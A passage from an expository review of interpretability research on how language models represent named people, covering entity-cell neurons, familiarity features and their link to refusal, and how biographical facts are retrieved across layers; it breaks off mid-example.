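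Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for how far a model treats a sequence of n tokens as one unit:

ψ = (drop for the last token itself + Σ ± drop for each nearby earlier token) / (1 + 2n)

The score for a sequence of tokens is a sum of drops in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layers 1 and 9. At every token in the sequence, probes predict the tokens one and two places back. A drop raises the score if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and lowers it if the token lies outside. For example, Calgary becomes "Cal", "g" and "ary". The incomplete sequence "g", "ary" gets a lower score because the probability of "Cal", which lies outside it, also drops at both tokens.

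The score is a poor way to list the names a model knows. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45 percent were multi-token words or named entities, and it found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the sequences were multi-token words or named entities.

Erasure also doesn't prove that the spelling is gone. A probe can fail because the model has re-encoded the tokens in a form the probe cannot read, and attention can still read the earlier tokens at their own positions. The tests of subjects used only ones the model knew, which is a more important gap for separability. Testing an invented Michael Duncan would show whether erasure is part of processing names in general or a trace of what the model has learned about a particular person. Feucht and colleagues leave tests of fictional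 names and non-famous people to later work.

### Finding an entity cell

In 2026, Yona and colleagues returned to the idea of single neurons, which they called entity cells by analogy with the brain's hypothetical grandmother cells. They started with 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. For each entity, they gave the model two prompts of the form "The reputation of Barack Obama" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

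Some neurons are active on almost any text, so the researchers first measured each neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ on 399 unrelated statements. They then scored each neuron as follows, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

z = (activation − μ) / σ

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest stability becomes the candidate cell. A neuron with z values of 8 and 10 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a stability of 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 30 has a higher mean but a stability of only about 18, because its activation varies too much with the wording. Because the mean is squared, a neuron can also be selected for being unusually inactive.

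Two prompts are very few for this formula. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 is only moderately active, but its stability is about 1,800 because the two numbers happen to be close. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 530,000 MLP neurons, so coincidences like this must occur. The researchers acknowledge that two prompts can make the result for any one entity unstable.

But coincidence cannot account for the overall pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. If they were coincidences spread evenly over the model's 28 layers, about 21 percent would be there. The researchers also repeated the search in a version of the model further trained to follow instructions. They found the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, which would be unlikely if tiny accidental differences had determined which cell came top.

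The concentration in early layers may have another explanation. The two prompts differ only in a word before the name, and in early layers little information about that word has reached the name's position. Early neurons' activations will therefore be more stable across the two prompts, which raises their scores whether or not they identify anyone. Comparing each neuron with others in its own layer would remove this advantage.

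The search also gave consistent results when a name was written in different ways. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The FBI and Paris cases are better evidence that a neuron represents more than spelling, because a misspelled "Obama" usually keeps some of its letters, while "Paris" in another script may keep none. These are only a few examples, and Obama is the only person among them.

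### What the cells can do

In the suppression test described earlier, 131 of the 200 cells passed the researchers' checks for a causal role. This seems to conflict with the athlete study, in which no small set of neurons carried all of Jordan's facts, but the two studies used different interventions, models and people. The athlete study replaced a neuron's activation with its average, while Yona and colleagues reversed it, which can disrupt recall even if the neuron normally contributes little. Obama is also far more famous than most of the 1,500 athletes. Running both interventions on the same people in the same model would show which difference matters.

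In the injection experiment, where a cell had to stand in for a missing name, the researchers moved the chosen neuron away from its average over many entities:

new activation = average + α × (the entity's activation − average)

When α = 1, the neuron takes the value it has when the name is present. The researchers tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. The resulting success rate was 63.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the controls. This rate covers only the 109 questions the model could already answer, out of 262 about entities that had passed the suppression test.

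Under a stricter criterion, the answer had to regain at least 30 percent of the probability it had with the name present and beat both controls by a clear margin. One neuron met this criterion for 74 of the 131 entities, and five neurons together met it for 75, so adding the next four on the list hardly ever helps when one is not enough. For the remaining entities, either the identity is spread over neurons that the stability score does not find, or the neuron only assists a process that needs other parts of the name.

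### Names that share a cell and people without one

Passing the checks does not guarantee that a neuron represents only one entity. In the list of 200 entities, Atlético de Madrid and Madrid share an entity cell that passes for both the football club and the city. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a cell that passes for both. Suppressing either neuron disrupts facts about both members of its pair. Troy and Helen of Troy share a cell too, but it passes only for the city.

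One figure can also have two entity cells. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different cells, and both pass. If entity cells stood for individuals, there should be only one. These neurons seem to stand for something closer to topics, which can be narrower or broader than a single person.

Other cases support the idea that neurons detect combinations of tokens. George VI, George Washington and George W. Bush each have a different top neuron, and so do Muhammad and Muhammad Ali. If neurons detected only single tokens, one neuron for "George" could have been the top neuron for all three Georges. But of these five names, only George VI passes the suppression checks, so the evidence that the model uses these neurons is weak. A more direct test would apply the Michael Duncan problem to a neuron that passes. A neuron for Barack Obama should not respond to Michelle Obama or to an invented Barack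 Jordan. If it responds to Michelle, it may be a neuron for the surname or the family.

The cells of 26 of the 48 people on the list (54 percent) pass, compared with 69 percent for places, organisations and other entities. With only 48 people, some of the gap may be chance, but shared names would also help to explain it. Fame does not guarantee a usable cell, since the cells for Elizabeth II, Mark Twain and Johann Sebastian Bach all fail.

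Some of the 26 cells also may not represent individual people. David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter are first names with millions of bearers, and "Prince" is an ordinary noun as well as a musician's name. Krishna, Rama and Thor are deities. The other 17 cells are for people whose names usually identify them. A neuron can respond steadily to "David" and affect recall of whatever the model associates with the name without the model identifying which David is meant. For most of the list, "a neuron for a name or topic" is a safer description than "a neuron for a person", though both may fit for someone like Obama.

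### Other models

Yona and colleagues found much weaker results when they applied the same procedure to four models outside the Qwen family, as the table shows. The injection test for these models used the five highest-ranked neurons for each entity.

| Model | Cells that pass suppression, of 200 | Cells that also pass injection | Exact match across ways of writing a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
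| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

The corresponding numbers for Qwen2.5-7B are 131 and 75. In OLMo, which has the best injection results of the four, suppressing a cell also damaged recall of the control entity. The checks may explain part of the gap, because one requires a cell to be in an early layer, and the top neurons in these models tend to be deeper.

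Results were mixed even in Qwen3-8B, a close relative of Qwen2.5-7B. Only 42 entities met the conditions for inclusion in the injection test, and activating the right cell beat the controls less consistently than in Qwen2.5-7B. The Obama and Trump comparison was noisy in Qwen3-8B, so the researchers presented London and Paris instead, which separated more cleanly. The cleaner pair is a reasonable illustration of the effect but gives little evidence of how common it is.

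Research on other kinds of specialised neurons shows similar variation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a 2026 audit, looked for neurons selective for English or Chinese in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the effect held clearly in both directions in only five. The results also depended on how the researchers ranked neurons by importance. The stability score is one such ranking, and researchers using a different one might find other cells, or find them in other models.

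A model could also form a usable identity without concentrating it in a single neuron. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the whole pattern of activation for a name carries over from one question to another. In one example, they replaced the name of one piece of software, SLIB, with another, JDeveloper, in a question about its programming language, and recorded how the vectors halfway through a model changed. They then added that change to the vectors for a question about the software's developer and compared the effect on the answer with that of actually replacing the name.

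In small Qwen and Llama models, the transferred change removed 45 and 49 percent of the error that results from predicting no effect. In a small Gemma model, it removed 22 percent, or 58 to 68 percent in later runs that restored the marker Gemma normally receives at the start of a text. Much of what a name contributes therefore does not depend on the question, including in model families where entity cells are weak.

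But in the small models, the transferred change mostly pushed the model towards the same answer to both questions. It might make "Oracle Corporation", the developer of JDeveloper, more likely even when the question asked for the programming language. Chen and colleagues did not find that the change reliably pushed the model towards the correct answer to each question.

The injection results for entity cells could have the same weakness. If activating the Obama cell makes "Michelle" more likely after any question, "Michelle" could enter the top five for "Who is the spouse of X?" without the model having combined the person with the relation. Yona and colleagues raise the related concern that their scores, which rely mostly on the first token of an answer, may reflect words the cell primes. Asking where X was born while the Obama cell is active would help to show whether the cell supplies associations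 or an identity. If "Michelle" rises as much as it does for the spouse question, the cell supplies associations with Obama. If "Hawaii" rises instead, the cell supplies an identity that the rest of the model can use to answer different questions.

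## How a language model registers that a name is familiar

A language model can recognise a name without being able to place it, as people sometimes do, because its signal for whether it recognises someone is separate from its representation of who the person is and of any fact about them. A direction that carries this signal is a familiarity feature. It should respond to both Michael Jordan and Angela Merkel, so it does not distinguish between them, and it does not encode Jordan's sport or Merkel's office. An entity cell for Obama should respond to him but not to other famous people.

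A familiar name need not belong to a real person. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) defines familiarity as the likelihood that related claims or entities appeared in a model's training data. Well-known fictional characters are therefore familiar, and Sherlock Holmes is more familiar than almost any real person. Newly constructed names are unfamiliar.

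### Finding the features

To look for familiarity features, Ferrando and colleagues first sorted names by whether a model had learned about them. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, on facts recorded there. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can get a fact right by chance, or can have learned about a player but not the particular facts in the test.

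They then used SAEs to find the features active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

s(known) = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature's score for detecting known entities is the fraction of known entities for which it is active minus the fraction of unknown ones. The score for detecting unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. Suppose feature A is active for 90 of 100 known players and 5 of 100 unknown ones. Its score for detecting known players is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A feature that is active for every name scores 0, because it does not separate the two groups.

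Feature A may do worse on other types of entity. If it scores 0.70 for films, 0.20 for cities and 0.60 for songs, its lowest score is 0.20. If feature B scores 0.60 for players, 0.65 for films, 0.55 for cities and 0.60 for songs, its lowest score is 0.55. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score, so they would prefer B, which is less accurate for players but works for all four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

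*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits two features in the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has about two billion weights. The best feature for known entities is in layer 13, and the best for unknown entities is in layer 15. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown, and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. As they expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often for these songs and the known-entity feature less often.

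The response to "Michael Joordan" is informative because a human reader would assume that the writer meant the basketball player. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" still led to the same entity cell. A model may be able to identify a person from a misspelled name while registering the name as unfamiliar, but these are single examples from different models.

Separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of the model's 26 and then level off. The features that work for all four types are also concentrated in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers are more specialised and less accurate. This is probably because the early layers first have to combine the tokens of a name and look it up. Until they have, "Wilson Brown" is just a common first name followed by a common surname. After that, a single feature can register whether the lookup succeeded,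 for a player, a film or a city. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not test this explanation.

### Steering towards refusal and invention

The features came from base models, which only continue text. Google also trained chat versions of Gemma 2 to answer questions and to decline when they lack the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted its refusals by searching for stock phrases. When they added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that end the question, the model refused almost every time for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and preventing the model from writing along the unknown-entity direction reduced them a lot.

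Steering also changed the model's answers about individual players. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, while adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering. Steering had similar but weaker effects on the larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B.

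The SAEs were fitted to the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. The familiarity signal was therefore already there before chat training, which seems to have connected it to refusal.

Familiarity also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the later attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

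This makes the refusals harder to interpret. If a model refuses to discuss a famous player after steering, the steering may have made his name register as unfamiliar, or it may have blocked access to stored facts about him. Refusals dropped when the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction, which is better evidence than the steering results that the model normally relies on that direction.

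### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models, answers a question about a person. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token on a particular prompt. One example used the name Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar to the model. When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "pickleball", a reasonable guess because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could not find a record of him.

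The graph for the apology shows two competing pathways. The question activates features related to sport, which push the model to name a sport. Meanwhile, features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so these are active by default. Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that the model declines by default.

The name then strengthens the refusal. Its individual tokens and a generic feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which promote the "can't answer" features. The "unknown name" features also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Nothing about Batkin suppresses either group of features, so the signal for an apology is stronger than the signal for a sport.

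Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The model treats a name as unknown unless it has learned something about the person that overrides this default, so it does not have to detect that Batkin is a stranger. This is probably easier to learn than the reverse, because the training data includes the names of the people the model learns about but cannot include every stranger's name.

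This circuit uses generic knowledge about people to refuse by default, and knowledge of individuals to make exceptions. Recognizing "Michael" as a first name promotes refusal, and only the features for a particular Michael can cancel that effect. If an engineer deleted the features for Michael Jordan, the model should go back to refusing questions about him. If the deletion removed the facts about him but left the familiarity signal, the model might invent answers instead.

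The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin suppressed the refusal, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan was unexpectedly not enough to make Claude refuse. The interventions that did work had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. In Gemma 2, by contrast, adding the unknown-entity direction did make the model refuse to discuss a famous player. Jordan's own features may have continued to suppress the refusal in Claude, whereas the intervention in Gemma also reduced attention to the name. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in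 many other ways.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user asks for. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

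For Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active, and activating them made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Declining would have been the right response, but recognising Karpathy's name had switched off the refusal. Invented answers can arise this way, but little can be concluded from one name about how many do.

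People who share a name with someone famous should cause a similar problem. If a user asks where an obscure plumber called Michael Jordan went to school, the name could still activate the basketball player's features and suppress the refusal. The word "plumber" might prevent this. Researchers could add such descriptions to famous names and check whether the "can't answer" features become active again.

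Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The best feature in an older Gemma chat model separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to text about things nobody had disclosed or explained, such as the cause of a fire. The test left out basketball players because the model refused nearly every question about them, so it is unclear whether the feature works for people.

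### Famous, obscure and invented names

If familiarity features only detected whether a person exists, they would respond equally to a famous athlete and to one from a lower league. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. He used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. He asked the models questions such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." He read the activations at the last token of the question because an unusual spelling could directly affect those at the name itself.

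He trained linear probes on these activations, and he also measured how concentrated the activity was in each MLP layer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, each of the four has p = 0.25 and the concentration is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If only one neuron is active, the concentration is 1. Brzezinka suggested that recalling a person might involve a few strongly active neurons, while guessing might spread the activity more widely. He also calculated the entropy of the p values, a related measure, and reported whichever of the two separated the names better.

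The table shows the AUROC for athletes across the four models. The last column is for a classifier that uses only the number of tokens in each name.

| Comparison | Concentration or entropy | Linear probe | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.946–0.984 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.612–0.681 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.971–1.000 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.518–0.694 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.699–0.824 | 0.819–0.913 | 0.515–0.638 |

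Real but obscure athletes are about as easy to separate from famous ones as invented athletes are, so the signal depends much more on whether the model is likely to have learned about a person than on whether the person is real. The lowest score for separating obscure from invented names, 0.699, is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because scores of about 0.70 could arise by chance when Brzezinka shuffled the labels of famous and invented names and again picked the best layer.

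Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own tokens and split rare ones into pieces. In the two smaller models, a famous athlete's name had 3.19 tokens on average and an invented one 3.90, so a classifier can tell them apart better than chance from token count alone. But token count cannot explain the main result, because in the two larger models it separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of only 0.518, while the activations reached at least 0.971.

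The signal is not specific to people either. Probes trained on one group, such as writers, usually worked well on the others. The exceptions involved cities, for which the prompt used a different question, "What is X?" When Brzezinka used the neutral question "What do you know about X?" for both cities and writers, the probes transferred to cities almost perfectly. A familiarity signal is thus a poor candidate for generic person knowledge.

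Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The probes separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in every model. But under a strict standard of five correct answers out of five, the largest model succeeded for 19 of the 42 famous athletes and the smallest for none. The probes were much worse at predicting which famous athletes a model would get wrong. In the tests with enough cases of each kind, their AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929, with no consistent pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

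### Degrees of familiarity

Comparing famous people with invented ones cannot show whether familiarity comes in degrees. Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) uses the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, divided into ten bands by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented names of similar token length. It tests twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM were trained extensively on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models without that emphasis.

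He trained a probe to separate names in the three highest popularity bands from invented names, then checked whether its score rose with popularity among the real names. He measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlations were 0.35 to 0.57 for Bielik models, 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, 0.09 for Gemma-4 and between −0.01 and 0.11 for Qwen3. The probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could separate real from invented names, but their scores were hardly related to how well known a real person was.

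Training on Polish text affected the correlation more than model size, which did not reliably strengthen it. The best evidence comes from comparing PLLuM models with the models they were built from. The correlation rose from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in its PLLuM descendant, and from 0.102 to 0.277 in a similar pair based on Mistral NeMo. The models in each pair have the same size and architecture, so the additional Polish training is the likely cause. Training data therefore seems to determine how finely a model distinguishes degrees of familiarity.

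The probe's examples of real names were all popular, so the probe partly measures popularity by design. This could raise the correlations, but it does not explain why they differ between models tested with the same kind of probe. Page views are also an imperfect stand-in for how often a name appeared in training, because they come from a recent twelve-month period after the models' training data ended.

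Spelling accounts for some of the separation between real and invented names. A classifier given only the letter sequences in a name reached an AUROC of 0.786, while the activation probes reached 0.859 to 0.934 on the largest model from each family. Invented names evidently look slightly unusual even when they follow Polish word patterns, and a probe could use this. The activations contain more information than the spelling classifier can detect, but a probe score near 0.9 is weaker evidence of familiarity when spelling alone gives nearly 0.8.

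### Steering familiarity in Gemma-4

Gemma-4-12B was the only model of the four that Brzezinka tested for refusals that ever declined to answer, so he used it to find out whether familiarity influences refusal. He took the average activation for famous athletes at layer 30 and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. He scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d, and added it to the residual stream h:

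h → h + α × (‖h‖ / √3840) × d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and 3,840 is the number of values in h. At α = −24, which pushes the model towards "unfamiliar", refusals for famous athletes rose from 24 to 100 percent. At α = 8, which pushes it towards "familiar", refusals for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones.

Since √3840 is about 62, the added vector was about 39 percent of the length of h in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Both vectors are much shorter than those Ferrando and colleagues added. Brzezinka added his vectors at every position while the model generated text, so the experiment does not show that the model's initial processing of the name normally controls its refusal. He also computed the direction from the same athletes he tested it on.

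Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal. They made the output incoherent at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. An arbitrary disturbance of the model therefore does not explain the refusals. But famous athletes also differ from the others in popularity and in how their names look, so the familiarity direction may combine several properties.

A model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer the question. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4 declined to answer between 52 and 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of the time for cities. Whether it declines seems to depend on the type of subject as well as on familiarity, perhaps because its developers trained it to be careful with biographies.

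Brzezinka found a second direction, in layer 44, that affects refusal more directly and has little in common with the familiarity direction (their cosine similarity is −0.14). Pushing the model's activations against this second direction cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73 to 36 percent, but pushing them towards refusal had no effect for famous athletes.

Counting refusals is a poor way to find out whom a model recognises. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some of the models it tested often declined to describe someone whose name they did not recognise, while others always produced a confident biography. Its measure of recognition, NameRank, gives no credit for a biography that states nothing true of the intended person, however fluent it is.

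### Self-knowledge or a guess from frequency

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that familiarity features may be a form of self-knowledge, representing what the model can recall. They based their labels on the model's own answers rather than an outside measure of fame, so a feature with a high separation score tracks what this model knows. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features specific to Michael Jordan activate the "known answer" features, which suggests that the signal depends on the model having stored something about him.

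The features may detect something simpler, namely how often a name appeared in training. Models store more facts about people who appear often in training, so a frequency detector would also separate known from unknown entities. It would produce the Karpathy mistake too, because a frequent name can lead the model to answer confidently even when it never learned the fact in question. Neither the refusals nor the steering results rule this out, since a developer could also train a model to decline questions about rare names.

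Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model was more likely to answer "yes" than "no" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to questions about known entities made "yes" less likely, and adding the known-entity direction to questions about unknown entities made it slightly more likely. The signal can therefore influence the model's answers about its own knowledge, but those answers are unreliable. The researchers caution that this kind of awareness may apply only to recalling facts, not to other kinds of self-knowledge.

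Brzezinka found some evidence that familiarity scores reflect more than how often a name appeared in training. The scores helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B even after he controlled for page views and entity type. But Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities, which is very few for such an analysis. Page views are also an imperfect measure of training frequency, so the familiarity score may just be a better one.

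The evidence supports limited self-knowledge. The signal usually indicates whether a model has learned something about a person, but not whether it has learned the fact in question. To test whether the signal depends on what the model can recall or on how often it has seen a name, researchers could train a model on two groups of invented people. Names in the first group would appear a thousand times in lists with no other information, and names in the second would appear ten times, each time with a full biography. The signal would mainly track frequency if the first group became more familiar, and recall if the second did.

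## How biographical facts are retrieved

Once a language model has recognised the name Michael Jordan, it still has to find the fact needed to answer a prompt. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). An attribute is a fact about a person in this form, though many papers use the word for the object alone.

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts the next word from the vector at "of", so information about Jordan has to move there from his name. Most of what researchers know about how this happens comes from experiments between 2022 and 2024 on models that were small even then. Tests on newer models have confirmed some of those findings and complicated others.

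### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, which removes information about who the prompt is about, so the model will probably answer wrongly. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let the computation continue. If the right answer returns, that vector carried information needed for the answer.

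They measured two effects on the probability P of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "basketball" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 after the researchers restore the vector at "Jordan" in one layer. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this vector recovers 60 percent of the probability lost to the noise.

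The noise affects only the name, so the model can still use "plays the sport of" to predict a sport, which may explain the 0.10. The total effect therefore measures what the name adds to this generic prediction. As in other patching experiments, the name may add nothing more specific than "basketball player".

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, which was a new finding. Restoring only the output of the MLPs at the name raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

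They then restored a vector at the name while keeping the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring vectors from higher layers mostly still did. Recall must therefore depend on how the MLPs in between change the name's vector.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these middle MLPs retrieve what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, and tested this by editing the weights of a single layer. Causal tracing alone cannot establish where a fact is stored, because restoring the vector in layer 15 also restores everything that the first 15 layers have added to it.

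### Three steps from name to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. In their account, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the last token of the name, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads then extract the attribute.

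To observe enrichment, researchers converted the vector for a person's name into scores for words, as if it were the model's final output. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The researchers then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In GPT-2, it was 4.1 percent for the average of the name's embeddings before any layer had processed them.

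Most of the enrichment comes from early MLPs. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at the name reduced the share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. This agrees with the causal tracing result that MLPs are important, but places much of their effect in earlier layers. The Wikipedia measure gives little evidence of how much of the information is specific to the individual. "Football" and "quarterback" would count as successes for Montana even if his vector contained only information that the model also had for other quarterbacks.

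The researchers blocked attention from the final position to selected words across several consecutive layers to find out when information reaches that position. They did this by setting the query-key score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Blocking the name cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation before the critical information about the person. This order held whether the relation came before or after the name in the prompt.

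Attention layers then extract the fact from the name's vector. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top word. This fell to 30.2 percent when the final position could not attend to the name. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th in the name's vector on average, so the attention heads do more than copy the vector's most prominent word.

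Attention heads also seem to store some facts themselves. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, some head's weights linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads. An attention head might therefore still supply Joe Montana's sport after an engineer removed it from the early MLPs. This analysis is approximate because it applies the heads to plain token embeddings rather than to the enriched vectors they normally read.

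### The order of events in newer models

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested whether the relation also arrives first in four more recent models, with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. Agarwal took the vector at the end of one prompt, such as one about the language of Japan, and patched it into the end of another, such as one about the capital of France.

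When the patch was in a middle layer, the model usually answered "French", applying the new relation to the original country. In late layers it usually answered "Japanese", so the vector now carried the answer from the other prompt. Across the four models, the new relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the new entity did. The size of this gap depended on the success rate required of a patch, but the order was the same at every threshold Agarwal tried.

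If the model retrieves facts about people in the same way, the vector at the end of the Jordan prompt should at some point indicate that the answer is a sport without yet specifying basketball. At this position, the model would then be using generic knowledge about people, that an athlete has a sport, before knowledge about the individual. But Agarwal's prompts covered topics such as countries, verbs, adjectives and chemical elements, not people. An equivalent test could patch from "Lionel Messi is from the country of" into the Jordan prompt. Patching at a middle layer should produce the United States, and patching at a late layer should produce Argentina.

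Patching at the entity's own token succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time in early layers. Agarwal takes this to mean that information about the entity is available from the start but delivered later. In the very first layers, however, replacing the vector for "France" with the vector for "Japan" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the patch would succeed even if the model had not yet retrieved anything about either country.

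### Relations as linear maps

Between the name's vector and the answer lie many layers of non-linear computation. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations one matrix and one offset can approximate all of it:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the last token of the subject's name in some intermediate layer, and o is the vector in the last layer that the model converts into its answer. The matrix W and the offset b belong to the relation, so the same W and b should give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "tuba" for Carol Jantsch. The researchers calculated W, rather than training it, by measuring how small changes in s changed o for eight example subjects and averaging the results. This underestimates the size of the changes, so they multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

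An invented example in two dimensions shows how the map works. Suppose the first number in a person's vector separates basketball players from soccer players, and the second separates Americans from Argentinians. Jordan is (2, 1) and Messi is (−1, −2). The map outputs two scores, the first for "basketball" and the second for "soccer". For the relation "plays the sport of", let β = 1, let W have rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let b = (0, 1).

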